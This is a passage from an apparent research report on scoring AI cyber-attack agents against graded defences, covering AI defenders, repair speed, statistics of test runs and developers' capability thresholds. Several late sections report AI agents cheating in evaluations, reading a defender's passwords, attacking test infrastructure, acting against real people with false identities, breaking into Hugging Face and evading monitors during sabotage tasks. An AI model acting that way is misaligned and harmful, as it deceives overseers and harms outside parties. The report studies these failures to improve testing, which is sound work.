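| Defender | Cost of the attack | Cost of the defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,900 | 0 | 10,900 |
| Simple rule: act on every alert | 2,100 | 10,100 | 12,200 |
| Trained program | 1,800 | 12,500 | 14,300 |
| Program trained with false alarms | 3,000 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| Human operators | 1,800 | 1,100 | 2,900 |

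The simple rule, the first trained program and the humans all cut the damage from the attack by more than 80%. Judged by attack success alone, they would look about equally good. But the two automated defenders disrupted the network so much that doing nothing would have caused less total harm, while the humans caused about a tenth as much disruption. Only two people faced this attack strategy, so the size of their lead is uncertain. Against the narrower strategy, doing nothing beat every automated defender and roughly matched the three people who faced it.

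A success curve for active defenders needs to account for whether the defender kept important services working as well as whether it stopped the attack. Testers could report the share of runs in which the defender did both and the share in which it only stopped the attack.

#### Why real defenders may hold back

Companies may not use AI defenders as freely as researchers do. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports the reasoning of Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. An attacker's program gets a clear signal of success because an exploit either works or fails, while defensive work often has no such signal. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, but a mistaken defensive action can shut down the business it was supposed to protect. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive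 action and answer for it, so defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can."

The contests and the 37-machine network both support the point about mistakes. Human approval would also take time. On the 30-machine network, the AI defenders needed 3–15 minutes for their first round of hardening. If approval had taken another 20 minutes, the defenders would have finished that round 23–35 minutes into the attack. When there was no defender, the attacker took its first flag after 22 minutes. A test with an AI defender that acts without permission may therefore overstate how well a real company would do.

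The National Academies expect advances in AI to favour attackers in the near term (*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, 2026). AISI is more hopeful about defence. Its *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces a post written with Chismon's agency, describes how AI could help defenders harden systems, detect threats and respond. Both views could be right if defenders can eventually make automated action safe. Chismon says this problem is still unsolved, and suggests starting with low-risk uses such as summarising reports for human analysts.

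### Agents that set off alarms

A defender's chance of noticing an attack may depend more on what the attacker does than on how long the attack lasts, although the race at the start of this section was based on duration. If an attack takes 200 actions and each has a 0.5% chance of alerting the defender, the agent finishes unnoticed 37% of the time, whether it takes an hour or a week. An agent that needs 400 actions finishes unnoticed only 13% of the time, even if it works twice as fast.

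*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents behave when a network contains traps and defences. Its eight simulated company networks had 156 internal machines, 113 of which were decoys that played no part in the attack. Some networks had antivirus software, honeypots (fake services meant to catch intruders) or an AI defender that reacted to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins. Agents had up to 500 steps and two hours.

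GPT-5.5 did best, completing 31.7% of the tasks inside these networks in an average attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 15.0%, not counting 12 attempts it abandoned for safety reasons. When Liu and colleagues told the agents about specific weaknesses in advance, the best score rose to 46.3%.

When antivirus software removed an agent's malicious file, the agent could alter the file and quickly regain access. But agents repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also found their attacker noisy, even though they had told it to be stealthy, and they think their results probably overstate how well defenders detect attacks.

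The scores don't capture this noise well because they count the machines an agent controls, so an alarm lowers the score only if a defender reacts and gets in the way. Whether a company could stop an agent that scored 31.7% may depend on whether its security team checks the logs and responds. The main results also can't show how much success each defence prevented, because they compare different agents and different amounts of advance information, not the same network with and without its defences.

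Testers could learn more from such runs by recording when each alarm went off and letting the attack continue. They could then work out how often the agent would have finished before defenders responded, for response times of five minutes, an hour or a day. This method would work for a defender who ends the attack, but not for one who changes the network and forces the attacker to try something else.

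### When effort means speed of repair

Defenders can also respond over months by repairing flaws as researchers announce them. *VulnGym* (Della Penna, Parracino and colleagues, 2026) simulated a year on a 100-machine company network, using real flaws announced in 2020. New flaws lowered the defence level during the year, and repairs raised it again. Repairing a machine also removed any attacker on it, unless the attacker had secured a way to stay.

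The attackers were programs trained by trial and error, with skills modelled on two known hacking groups. One tried to steal or destroy data on at least three database machines, and the other tried to disable at least three. The defender had three policies for choosing what to repair first, and three repair speeds. Repairs took half as long at the fast speed as at the regular speed, and one and a half times as long at the slow speed. The table gives the share of 100 simulated years in which the attacker succeeded, for one of the two network layouts.

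| Attacker's goal | Repair first | No repairs | Slow | Regular | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal or destroy data | Most important machines | 100% | 56% | 30% | 3% |
| | Most severe flaws | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| | Best-connected machines | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Disrupt service | Most important machines | 100% | 98% | 94% | 81% |
| | Most severe flaws | 100% | 99% | 99% | 94% |
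| | Best-connected machines | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Each row is a success curve for a fixed network and attacker budget. In the first row, success falls steeply, and the 50% defence level lies between slow and regular repair. In the other rows, the attacker succeeds most of the time even against fast repair. For data theft, the choice of repair policy mattered more than speed, since slow repairs to the right machines worked better than fast repairs to the most severe flaws.

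Against the data thief at regular speed, the policy that worked was repairing the most important machines first. It took an average of 10 days to repair each flaw, compared with 7 days under each of the other policies, so a manager who judged the policies by average repair time, a common measure of performance, would have rejected it.

The results partly reflect how Della Penna and colleagues trained the attackers. They rewarded the attackers for reaching machines close to the databases, the same machines that the best policy protects. They also trained them without any defender, so the attackers could not learn to get round one. An AI agent that noticed its routes closing might change its plan, and the first curve might fall less steeply.

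The average time to reach the goal is also easy to misread. For data theft under the best policy, it rises from 125 days with no repairs to 315 days with fast repairs. But only 3% of attacks succeeded with fast repairs, so the 315-day average presumably covers about three attacks, all of which had to finish within the year.

### Can a fixed AI defender make the results repeatable?

A result against an active defender depends on the defender's skill as well as the attacker's. On the company network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, replacing one defender model with another shortened the attack from 12 hours to under five. This effect is harder to control with human defenders, because people differ in skill, get tired and learn the network, and few security teams would agree to defend against hundreds of test attacks.

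Using a fixed AI defender solves part of this problem. If testers publish the defender's model version, instructions, tools, passwords and head start, another laboratory can test a different attacker against the same defender. The result would still apply only to that defender, just as a safe's rating applies only to a list of tools, but everyone would know how the defender was set up.

A repeatable test can still end differently from run to run. A language model may choose different actions each time, so the attack can vary even when the defender is perfectly consistent. The programs in Nyberg and colleagues' test always gave the same response to the same observations, yet the total cost for the one trained with false alarms had a standard deviation of about 4,700 around its average of 8,600. With enough runs, other laboratories could expect to reproduce the spread of results, but not any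 particular result.

The rest of the test must also remain available. Balassone and colleagues can't repeat their contests because the company that hosted them closed the platform in June 2025. Nyberg and colleagues published their data and much of their code but can't share the network or the attack program. A defender that runs on a commercial model will stop working when its provider withdraws the model. An open-weight model would last longer, since testers can keep a copy.

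Testers also have to keep the two sides apart. In one of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' exercises, the attacker and defender shared a computer, and the attacker found the defender's instructions, which contained the administrator passwords. Blocked attackers sometimes attacked the system running the simulation. A result from such a run would be repeatable only if another attacker cheated in the same way.

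#### Frozen or improving defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see an advantage in letting the defender improve. Both sides can use newer models, so the test should stay difficult without anyone redesigning it. But if the attacker wins half the time in 2026 and half the time in 2027, this could mean that neither side has changed or that both have become much stronger. Testers need a frozen defender to track an attacker's progress and a current one to estimate the present danger. They could run both for a while and use the overlap to link the two sets of results.

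An AI developer could also, deliberately or not, train a model that exploits how a published defender behaves without getting better at beating other defenders. Testers could guard against this by keeping a second defender private and checking that agents rank in the same order against both.

The clearest scale would use one AI defender at several speeds. Testers could make it wait a day, an hour or five minutes before each response, while keeping its skill, tools and access the same. This would measure defender effort as speed of response, and would also show how much waiting for human approval weakens the defence. Testers would still need to check that faster levels are harder to attack, because a defender that acts sooner also makes its mistakes sooner. For example, alias2-mini locked itself out while defending the company network, and working faster might only have made this happen earlier.

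## Turning test results into a curve

The tester builds several levels of defence, either by adding controls or by making a defender respond faster, then runs many attacks against each level and summarises the results.

### Running the test

The tester first fixes the attacker's goal, starting access and budget. The goal should be something a program can check, such as administrative control of a named machine. The budget should specify tokens, hours, attempts, tools, internet access and any help from the person running the agent. That person's skill can matter a lot. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that both novices and technical users found the harder CTF puzzles very difficult with eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025, but that users without cyber expertise can now solve them all.

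The rest of the procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the agent's instructions, tools and scaffold using separate practice targets, then leave them unchanged.
2. Restore the network to the same state before every run, and change only the defence level.
3. Run the levels in random order, so that a slow day at the model's provider doesn't affect only one of them.
4. Repeat the attack at every level.
5. Record whether and when each run reached the goal, what it cost, and why it ended.
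6. Read the records of successful runs to check that the agent didn't cheat.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, does much of this when it measures how long a task AI agents can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff adjust the scaffold on a small practice set, then run each main task six times. They search the results for cheating, automatically and by hand, and check whether the agent had enough tokens.

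### Runs that end too soon

Suppose a tester makes ten runs at one defence level, with a limit of ten hours each. Six reach the goal, after 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9 hours. A technical fault ends another after four hours, and the time limit ends the remaining three.

The six successful runs took 5.5 hours on average, but this underestimates the time-to-compromise because it leaves out the slow runs. The other four runs are censored, meaning the tester knows only that three break-ins would have taken more than ten hours and one more than four. If the hourly chance of success is constant, the best estimate of the average time is the total running time divided by the number of successes. This gives (33 + 4 + 30)/6 = 11.2 hours, about twice the first figure. On the same assumption, about 83% of runs would succeed if the limit were 20 hours.

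For a stated budget of ten hours, the three runs that reached the limit do count as unsuccessful, because *p*(*d*, *b*) is the chance of success within that budget. They say nothing about whether the attack would have worked with more time. The run with the fault is different, since it never had its full ten hours. Counting it as a failure gives a success rate of 60%. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard way to handle censored data, uses each run only for as long as it lasted. At each success, it multiplies the share of attacks still going by the fraction of current runs that continue:

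9/10 × 8/9 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 34%

The third fraction has a 7 in it because the faulty run had already dropped out. The estimated success rate within ten hours is therefore 66%.

A run counts as a failure at that defence level if a defender removes the agent. It also counts as a failure if the agent gives up, although better instructions might have kept it going. Testers shouldn't stop runs just because they look hopeless and then treat them as censored. Treating a run as censored assumes that it had the same prospects as the others, and runs that looked hopeless probably had worse prospects.

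Leaving out unsuccessful attempts can also distort a scale of difficulty. METR bases the length of a task on the average time of the people who completed it. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the AI models' results by 28–47% but changed the estimated rate of progress by less than 10%.

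### Ability minus difficulty

The simplest model of a success curve compares the agent's ability, *θ*, with the difficulty of the defence, *δ*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*θ* − *δ*)))

The agent succeeds half the time when its ability equals the defence's difficulty. The slope *s* determines how quickly its success rate falls as the defence gets harder. Each extra unit of difficulty divides the odds of success (4 to 1 for an 80% chance) by e^*s*.

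This is the logistic model used in item response theory, which examiners developed to estimate student ability and question difficulty from the same answers. In one version, the Rasch model, every student has the same slope. Here, the agent replaces the student and the defence level replaces the question.

Companies already use a similar comparison in FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a method for expressing cyber risk in money. A FAIR analyst estimates a range for the attacker's capability and a range for the defence's resistance, both as percentiles of the attacker population. A computer then draws many pairs of values, and the share in which capability exceeds resistance is the probability that an attack succeeds. For example, if capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80, and resistance anywhere from 50 to 90, the attack succeeds about 28% of the time.

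The logistic model gives the same kind of answer if luck adds a random amount, drawn from a logistic distribution, to the difference between ability and difficulty. FAIR normally relies on experts' estimates of capability and resistance, while a success curve comes from actual attacks. FAIR's percentiles also shift when attackers improve. A control that stops 80% of attackers today may stop only 60% after a new AI agent becomes widely available.

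#### Fitting the curve

The figures below are invented. An agent makes 20 runs at each of five defence levels, with the same goal and budget throughout.

| Defence level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 19 | 16 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Observed success rate | 95% | 80% | 60% | 25% | 5% |
| Fitted success rate | 95% | 83% | 55% | 24% | 7% |

To fit the model, the tester uses the level number as the difficulty and finds the values of *θ* and *s* that make these results most likely, which are *θ* = 3.16 and *s* = 1.38. The 50% defence level is therefore 3.16, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.8 to 3.5. Each extra level divides the odds of success by about four (e^1.38), though the data are consistent with factors from 2.4 to 6.5.

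The slope can distinguish agents that share a 50% defence level. In the first hypothetical example, agents A and B both crossed 50% at level 3 and averaged 50% overall, but each additional level divides A's odds of success by about 19 and B's by only about 1.5.

The levels may not be equally far apart in difficulty, so the decimal in 3.16 means little by itself, but the tester can estimate the distances by testing several agents on the same levels. If the step from level 3 to 4 divides every agent's odds by nine and the step from 4 to 5 divides them by three, the first step is twice as large, because dividing by nine is the same as dividing by three twice. Testing several agents costs much less than hiring human experts to attack every level, but the estimated distances may not hold for humans or for very different agents.

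*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a person needs to complete it, and its model assumes that each doubling of that time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the effect of each doubling vary and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If difficulty rose as little across several levels of a defence scale, an agent could climb them with hardly any increase in ability.

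### How many runs are enough

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's Zero Energy network in all 12 of its runs, but its true success rate could be well below 100%. An agent with a true rate of *p* succeeds 12 times in a row with probability *p*^12. This probability is 2.5% when *p* is about 74%, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 100%. By the same calculation, an agent that failed all 12 runs could have a true success rate of up to 26%. An agent would need 36 successes in a row to raise the lower limit above 90%.

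The intervals are wider for intermediate results. On The Last Ones, one version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs, which gives an interval from 7% to 65%. The other succeeded in six of ten, which gives 26% to 88%. If the two versions were equally capable and had nine successes between them, a gap of three or more would appear about 37% of the time.

The next table shows roughly how many runs each of two agents needs at one defence level for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between them, at the usual 5% significance level.

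| True success rates | Runs per agent |
|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 21 |
| 60% and 40% | 95 |
| 55% and 45% | 389 |
| 90% and 80% | 197 |
| 10% and 5% | 432 |

Running each of the two Astra models 95 times on Zero Energy would cost about $57,000 at their median costs. Small differences in success rate are therefore expensive to measure on a large network, even at one level.

Testers can save money by choosing how many runs to make at each defence level. When the slope is known, a run at a level where the agent succeeds half the time gives about five times as much information about its ability as a run where it succeeds 95% of the time. A sensible plan is to make a few runs at every level, then concentrate on those where the success rate is around 50%. AISI's open-source tool, optstop, follows a similar principle, continuing to test where uncertainty is high and stopping where the estimates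 are precise or stable enough. Testers still need some runs at the extremes to estimate the slope and to check whether the agent has a small chance of success against the strongest defence.

#### Twenty runs on one network

Repeated runs on the same target tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, an AI system either succeeded in all its runs of a task or failed in all of them. If the runs had been independent, with the success rates that the simpler model predicted, the figure would have been about 60%. METR reports a similar pattern for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

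This affects how far a tester can generalise. Twenty runs count as 20 when the question is how often the agent breaks into that particular network. For other networks with the same controls, they count for much less. If results on the same network have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* runs are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 20 runs on one network are worth only three, while five runs on each of four networks are worth nine. A tester who wants to describe a level of defence in general should therefore build several networks at each level, even if this means fewer runs on each.

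### What each summary leaves out

The invented agent succeeded in 53 of its 100 runs, so its mean score is 53%, give or take about seven percentage points. As with agents A and B, the mean doesn't show which defences it beat.

The 50% defence level of 3.16 gives the agent's position on the scale, but not the slope of the curve or the agent's remaining chance against stronger defences, such as level 5, where it succeeded in one of 20 runs. Also reporting the 80% and 20% levels, which are about 2.2 and 4.2 here, would show how gradually the curve falls.

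Cost per success shows the effect of defence in money. If the average run cost rises from $20 to $70 as the defence gets stronger, the results are:

| Defence level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per run | $20 | $30 | $45 | $60 | $70 |
| Cost per success | $21 | $38 | $75 | $240 | $1,400 |

The last figure is very unreliable because it is based on one success. With one success in 20 runs, the confidence interval for the success rate is 0.1% to 25%, so the true cost per success could be from about $280 to $55,000. With no successes, the tester could give only a lower limit on the cost.

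Readers can calculate all these summaries from a table of runs, successes, times and costs at each level, but they cannot reconstruct the table from any of the summaries.

#### Task-length horizons

METR's time horizon is the closest existing measure to a 50% defence level. METR fits a logistic curve to an agent's success rate against task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. Because the length scale is logarithmic, the two horizons can be far apart. For example, if each doubling of length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.7, the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon.

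METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

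Other researchers have applied the method to cyber tasks. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes work from June 2025 that fitted curves to five benchmarks. A later study by Lyptus Research, covered in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, involved ten professional security experts. AISI uses its own suite of narrow cyber tasks.

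| Source | Success level and budget | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | 50%, one attempt | 6 minutes for the best models | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 50%, 2 million tokens | About 3 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80%, 2.5 million tokens | 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

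The two studies' doubling times are similar, but their horizons aren't comparable. Going from six minutes to three hours in about eight months would mean doubling every seven weeks, around three times as fast as either study's estimate. Most of the gap between the horizons therefore probably comes from differences in the tasks, budgets and estimates of human time.

AISI's tasks are also too short to fully measure the newest models. AISI reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of its trend, but the longest task in its suite takes a human 12 hours, so it couldn't tell how their reliability would fall on longer tasks. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

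Horizons use a unit that people understand, and they allow comparisons over several years. Their main weakness for judging defences is that a long task isn't necessarily well defended. Any error in the human times also carries over into the horizons. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest.

The method could still be useful for a scale of defence. Nguyen and Fithian use the term "capability anchoring" for the general technique of estimating difficulty from agents' results and then relating it to something people can interpret. If experts took 10 hours to break in at level 3 and 40 hours at level 4, a tester could report the 50% defence level in expert hours. This works only if the levels that take humans longer are also harder for agents. That relationship has sometimes been weak in other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian give the example of METR's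 attempt to extend its method to video understanding.

### The case for one score

A single score takes few resources to produce and is the easiest result to compare and track. Defence also has so many dimensions that a curve along one of them may not be much more useful than a single score. These are serious arguments for using one, and only some have complete answers.

The cost argument is strongest for building the test. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy alone. Removing controls from an existing network should cost much less than building another, though somebody still has to check that each version works. The runs needn't cost more. In the invented example, 100 runs spread over five levels give a mean score with a margin of error of seven percentage points, compared with ten for 100 runs at a single level with a 53% success rate.

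Single scores and curves can both be compared across agents that take exactly the same test, and anyone can average a published curve to get a single score. A combined index can also link tests when no single agent has taken all of them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, which put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. A set of defence levels from one laboratory can't draw on as much existing data.

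An index is also better for following progress over several years. AISI tests narrow cyber skills at four difficulty levels and autonomous attacks on ranges, but in July 2026 it summarised its results for two open-weight models by saying they were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. A minister can use that figure without knowing anything about the tests. The 50% defence level could serve the same purpose until agents pass the highest level. Testers would then have to add harder levels and run some of the same agents on both the old and new levels, as they would to extend an index.

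A single ability score can also be justified statistically. If every agent's curve has the same slope, the curves never cross, and the score is enough to predict an agent's success at every level. Nguyen and Fithian found that a common slope predicted METR's held-out results better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. But separate slopes are harder to estimate, so the result could partly reflect limited data. It also concerns the length of software tasks rather than levels of defence. In ExploitGym, the ranking of two models changed with the kind of software. Testers can check whether slopes differ, but they need many runs to detect small differences. With 100 runs per agent spread over five levels, a test would usually detect the difference between slopes of 1.4 and 0.4, but rarely the difference between 1.4 and 1.1.

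The objection about dimensions is harder to answer, because a curve follows only one of many possible orders for adding controls. Testers could instead run agents against varied combinations of controls and estimate a separate effect for each control. If software updates divide the odds of success by four and internal barriers divide them by three, the two together should divide them by 12. With five controls, testers would need to estimate only six quantities for an agent (its ability and five effects), rather than 32 success rates. This method fails if the controls interfere with each other or work only in combination, so some runs should test for that.

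Even this approach covers only one network. In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Ho ran four models on a simulated business website and a simulated water-treatment plant. Claude Haiku found seven of the website's 11 known flaws and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found eight, but at the plant Haiku found eight of ten and Codex Mini found two. The particular pairing of model and scenario accounted for 22% of the variance in Ho's scores for how safely the models worked, though some of this is chance because Ho ran each pairing only once. A benchmark with many kinds of target could predict performance on a new network better than a detailed curve from one range, but nobody seems to have tested this.

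### What distorts a curve

Weak instructions or a poor scaffold can make a defence look stronger than it is. Suppose 30% of the invented agent's runs fail at every level of defence because it misuses a tool. Its success rates become 67%, 56%, 42%, 18% and 4%, and the curve crosses 50% between levels 2 and 3 instead of between 3 and 4. Runs with no defence would reveal the problem, because the agent should then succeed almost every time. If it still fails 30% of the time, the tester should improve the setup or fit a curve with a maximum of 70%.

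Cheating has the opposite effect. An agent that finds the flag by attacking the testing software can succeed equally often at every level of defence, so the curve flattens above zero. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers can't assume it is rare.

Changing the token budget between levels can also distort a curve. AISI published success rates for capture-the-flag tasks at four difficulty levels, on two charts. Recent models had a limit of 2.5 million tokens on the two easier levels and 50 million on the two harder ones. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the hardest level, which no model could complete before April 2025. Joining the four levels into one curve would understate how steeply success falls with difficulty, because the harder tasks had 20 times the budget.

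#### Levels that every agent passes or fails

A level that every agent passes, or every agent fails, can't help rank them. If an agent succeeds in every run up to level 3 and fails in every run from level 4 up, the logistic model has no finite best estimate of the slope, and the 50% defence level could be anywhere between 3 and 4. Building an intermediate level solves this, for example by adding to level 3 only one of the two controls that separate it from level 4.

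Results near the top of a scale become uncertain even before every run succeeds. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had few very long tasks and the model could already do most of its tasks. Agents had improved faster than the test, even though METR had increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

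#### Tests made safer and less realistic

AISI used to give agents open internet access in its cyber ranges so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In July 2026 it ran 122 attacks with seven models on an old range and a new one. In ten of them, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created false identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. AISI stopped the tests and found no evidence of resulting harm.

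Agents had also acted outside their limits in tests by other organisations. OpenAI says its models reached the public internet during external evaluations with reduced safeguards. According to CyberScoop, the company plans to review external testers' requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test.

AISI is now adding detailed network controls to its ranges and no longer grants internet access by default. It is also introducing live monitoring that can block an agent's actions, and extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. In some of the July runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. Such runs shouldn't count as ordinary failures, because the agent was attempting a different task from the one the testers intended.

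These changes are necessary, but they alter the attacker's budget. An agent without internet access may fail where a real attacker would succeed. The effect could be greatest against strong defences, where the agent is more likely to need something it doesn't already have. Zero Energy gave agents no internet access, so its results aren't directly comparable with those from AISI's earlier, open ranges, even for the same model. Testers can partly make up for the lost access by providing local copies of common tools and documentation. They should also state the network rules alongside the token limit, and rerun a few older agents under the new rules to measure the difference.

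Live monitoring creates another kind of censored run. An agent may be more likely to break the rules when it is stuck, so the runs that the monitor stops probably had a lower chance of success than the others. The Kaplan–Meier method would then overestimate the success rate. Reporting the lowest and highest possible rates is safer. If eight of 20 runs succeed, eight fail and the monitor stops four, the success rate without the monitor would have been between 40% and 60%.

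## Capability thresholds in frontier safety policies

Large AI developers publish policies, often called frontier safety frameworks, that commit them to act when a model reaches a certain level of capability. They may have to add safeguards, restrict the model's release or stop developing it. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk in its policy. Several capability thresholds in these policies depend on how well the target is defended, so a success curve could help show whether a model has crossed them. But the policies seldom specify which defences they mean.

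### What the thresholds measure

The table summarises wording that the Forum collected from its members. Developers revise their policies often, so some of it may have changed since.

| Developer and level | Key words | What the threshold names |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or finds and exploits "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Defence level, or type of flaw |
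| OpenAI, Critical | Beats "hardened" systems or targets without human guidance | Defence level |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Takes over a "best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment" | Defence level |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Finds and exploits critical zero-days "before defenders can find and patch them" | Speed of defence |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | "Widespread economic damage" through fraud and scams | Scale of harm |
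| Microsoft, Critical | Helps a "low-skilled actor" exploit major flaws, or helps experts attack "hardened targets" | Uplift, or uplift at a defence level |
| Amazon | "Material uplift" for a "moderately skilled actor" looking for new flaws | Uplift |
| Anthropic | Can "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" | Uplift or automation |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift 1 | Enough uplift for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Uplift and scale of harm |

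Meta gives two examples of best practice, full patching and multi-factor authentication. The other clauses about defended targets list no controls, and the Forum notes little agreement on what counts as best practice. OpenAI rates a model High if it can automate an attack on a "reasonably hardened" target and Critical if it can carry out a novel attack on a "hardened" one, so the difference between the two levels depends partly on how "reasonably" is interpreted.

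Uplift is the extra ability a model gives a person. To measure it, testers need two success curves, one for people working with the model and one for similar people working without it. Suppose that at some defence level novices break in 5% of the time without the model and 25% with it. The policies don't specify whether 20 percentage points is "material" or "significant", and the Forum acknowledges that developers have to use their own judgement. Amazon measures uplift against other publicly available tools, so the same model would provide only five points of uplift if a rival's free model already got novices to 20%.

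Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework set its cyber uplift threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of high-impact attacks, which testers could have checked by comparing the cost per success with and without the model. The company later replaced this with the wording about expected harm. A success curve isn't enough to estimate harm, because harm also depends on how many targets people attack and how much each break-in costs the victim. If an agent breaks into 5% of the networks it attacks and each break-in does $500,000 of damage, attackers would have to target 40,000 networks to cause $1 billion of damage.

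The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model rated High, and requires them during development too for a model rated Critical. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta stops development if a model would uniquely enable one of the listed outcomes and the company can't reduce the risk, and it withholds a model that would give significant help towards one. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a pre-release review of the safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's October 2024 policy listed cyber capability as something to investigate, with no fixed set of safeguards attached.

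### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two criteria for the Critical level, and a model needs to meet only one:

- **Exploits:** without human intervention, it can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels "in many hardened real-world critical systems".
- **Attacks:** given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

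OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, as High. It reported that the model could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, it rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the first model to reach that level.

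The main evidence came from expert-led tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both. It escaped the browser's sandbox, which is supposed to contain an attack, and ran commands on the computer itself. On the operating system, it started with an ordinary user's permissions and gained full control. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the operating-system exploit took less than 12 hours.

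OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the card's finding that Astra and Sol both meet the Critical threshold. Two weeks later, AISI said that its Zero Energy results supported the rating. According to Thesis9, AISI considered the results evidence for the attack criterion in particular, because the models, given only a general goal, had devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened network.

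AISI's support covers GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It didn't test GPT-6.2 Sol, so OpenAI based its rating of that model on other evidence. According to Constantin, AISI finished its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, four days before OpenAI published the rating.

#### The safeguards

OpenAI designed its safeguards to protect against malicious users and against models that attack something without permission. To stop malicious users, it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, runs separate programs that look for misuse, and investigates suspicious activity afterwards. Accounts it considers higher-risk get a version of the model that refuses most requests with both offensive and defensive uses.

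OpenAI's Daybreak programme lets approved security professionals get fewer refusals. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on higher-risk cyber help and more vetting for people who want broader access, and that OpenAI still monitors approved users.

OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and tool use to guard against unauthorised actions by the model, and can stop a task partway through. It applies similar monitoring to its own staff's use of the model. The company also encrypts saved copies of Astra and requires the model to pass alignment tests before staff can use it.

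Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened these protections. It had also paused some training for two weeks, but that was because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber test in July.

Some of the safeguards have known weaknesses. When instructed to evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks, GPT-6 Astra sometimes succeeded. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better still at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. OpenAI also had to adjust what the GPT-6.2 models refuse after finding they had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's training.

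### What evidence showed that the targets were hardened?

OpenAI withheld the product names and detailed configurations of its two targets, along with the workings of the exploits, because some systems might still have the flaws. That is a good reason to delay publication, but outsiders can't yet check what "hardened" meant. OpenAI could publish the configurations once the makers have fixed the flaws and users have had time to install the updates.

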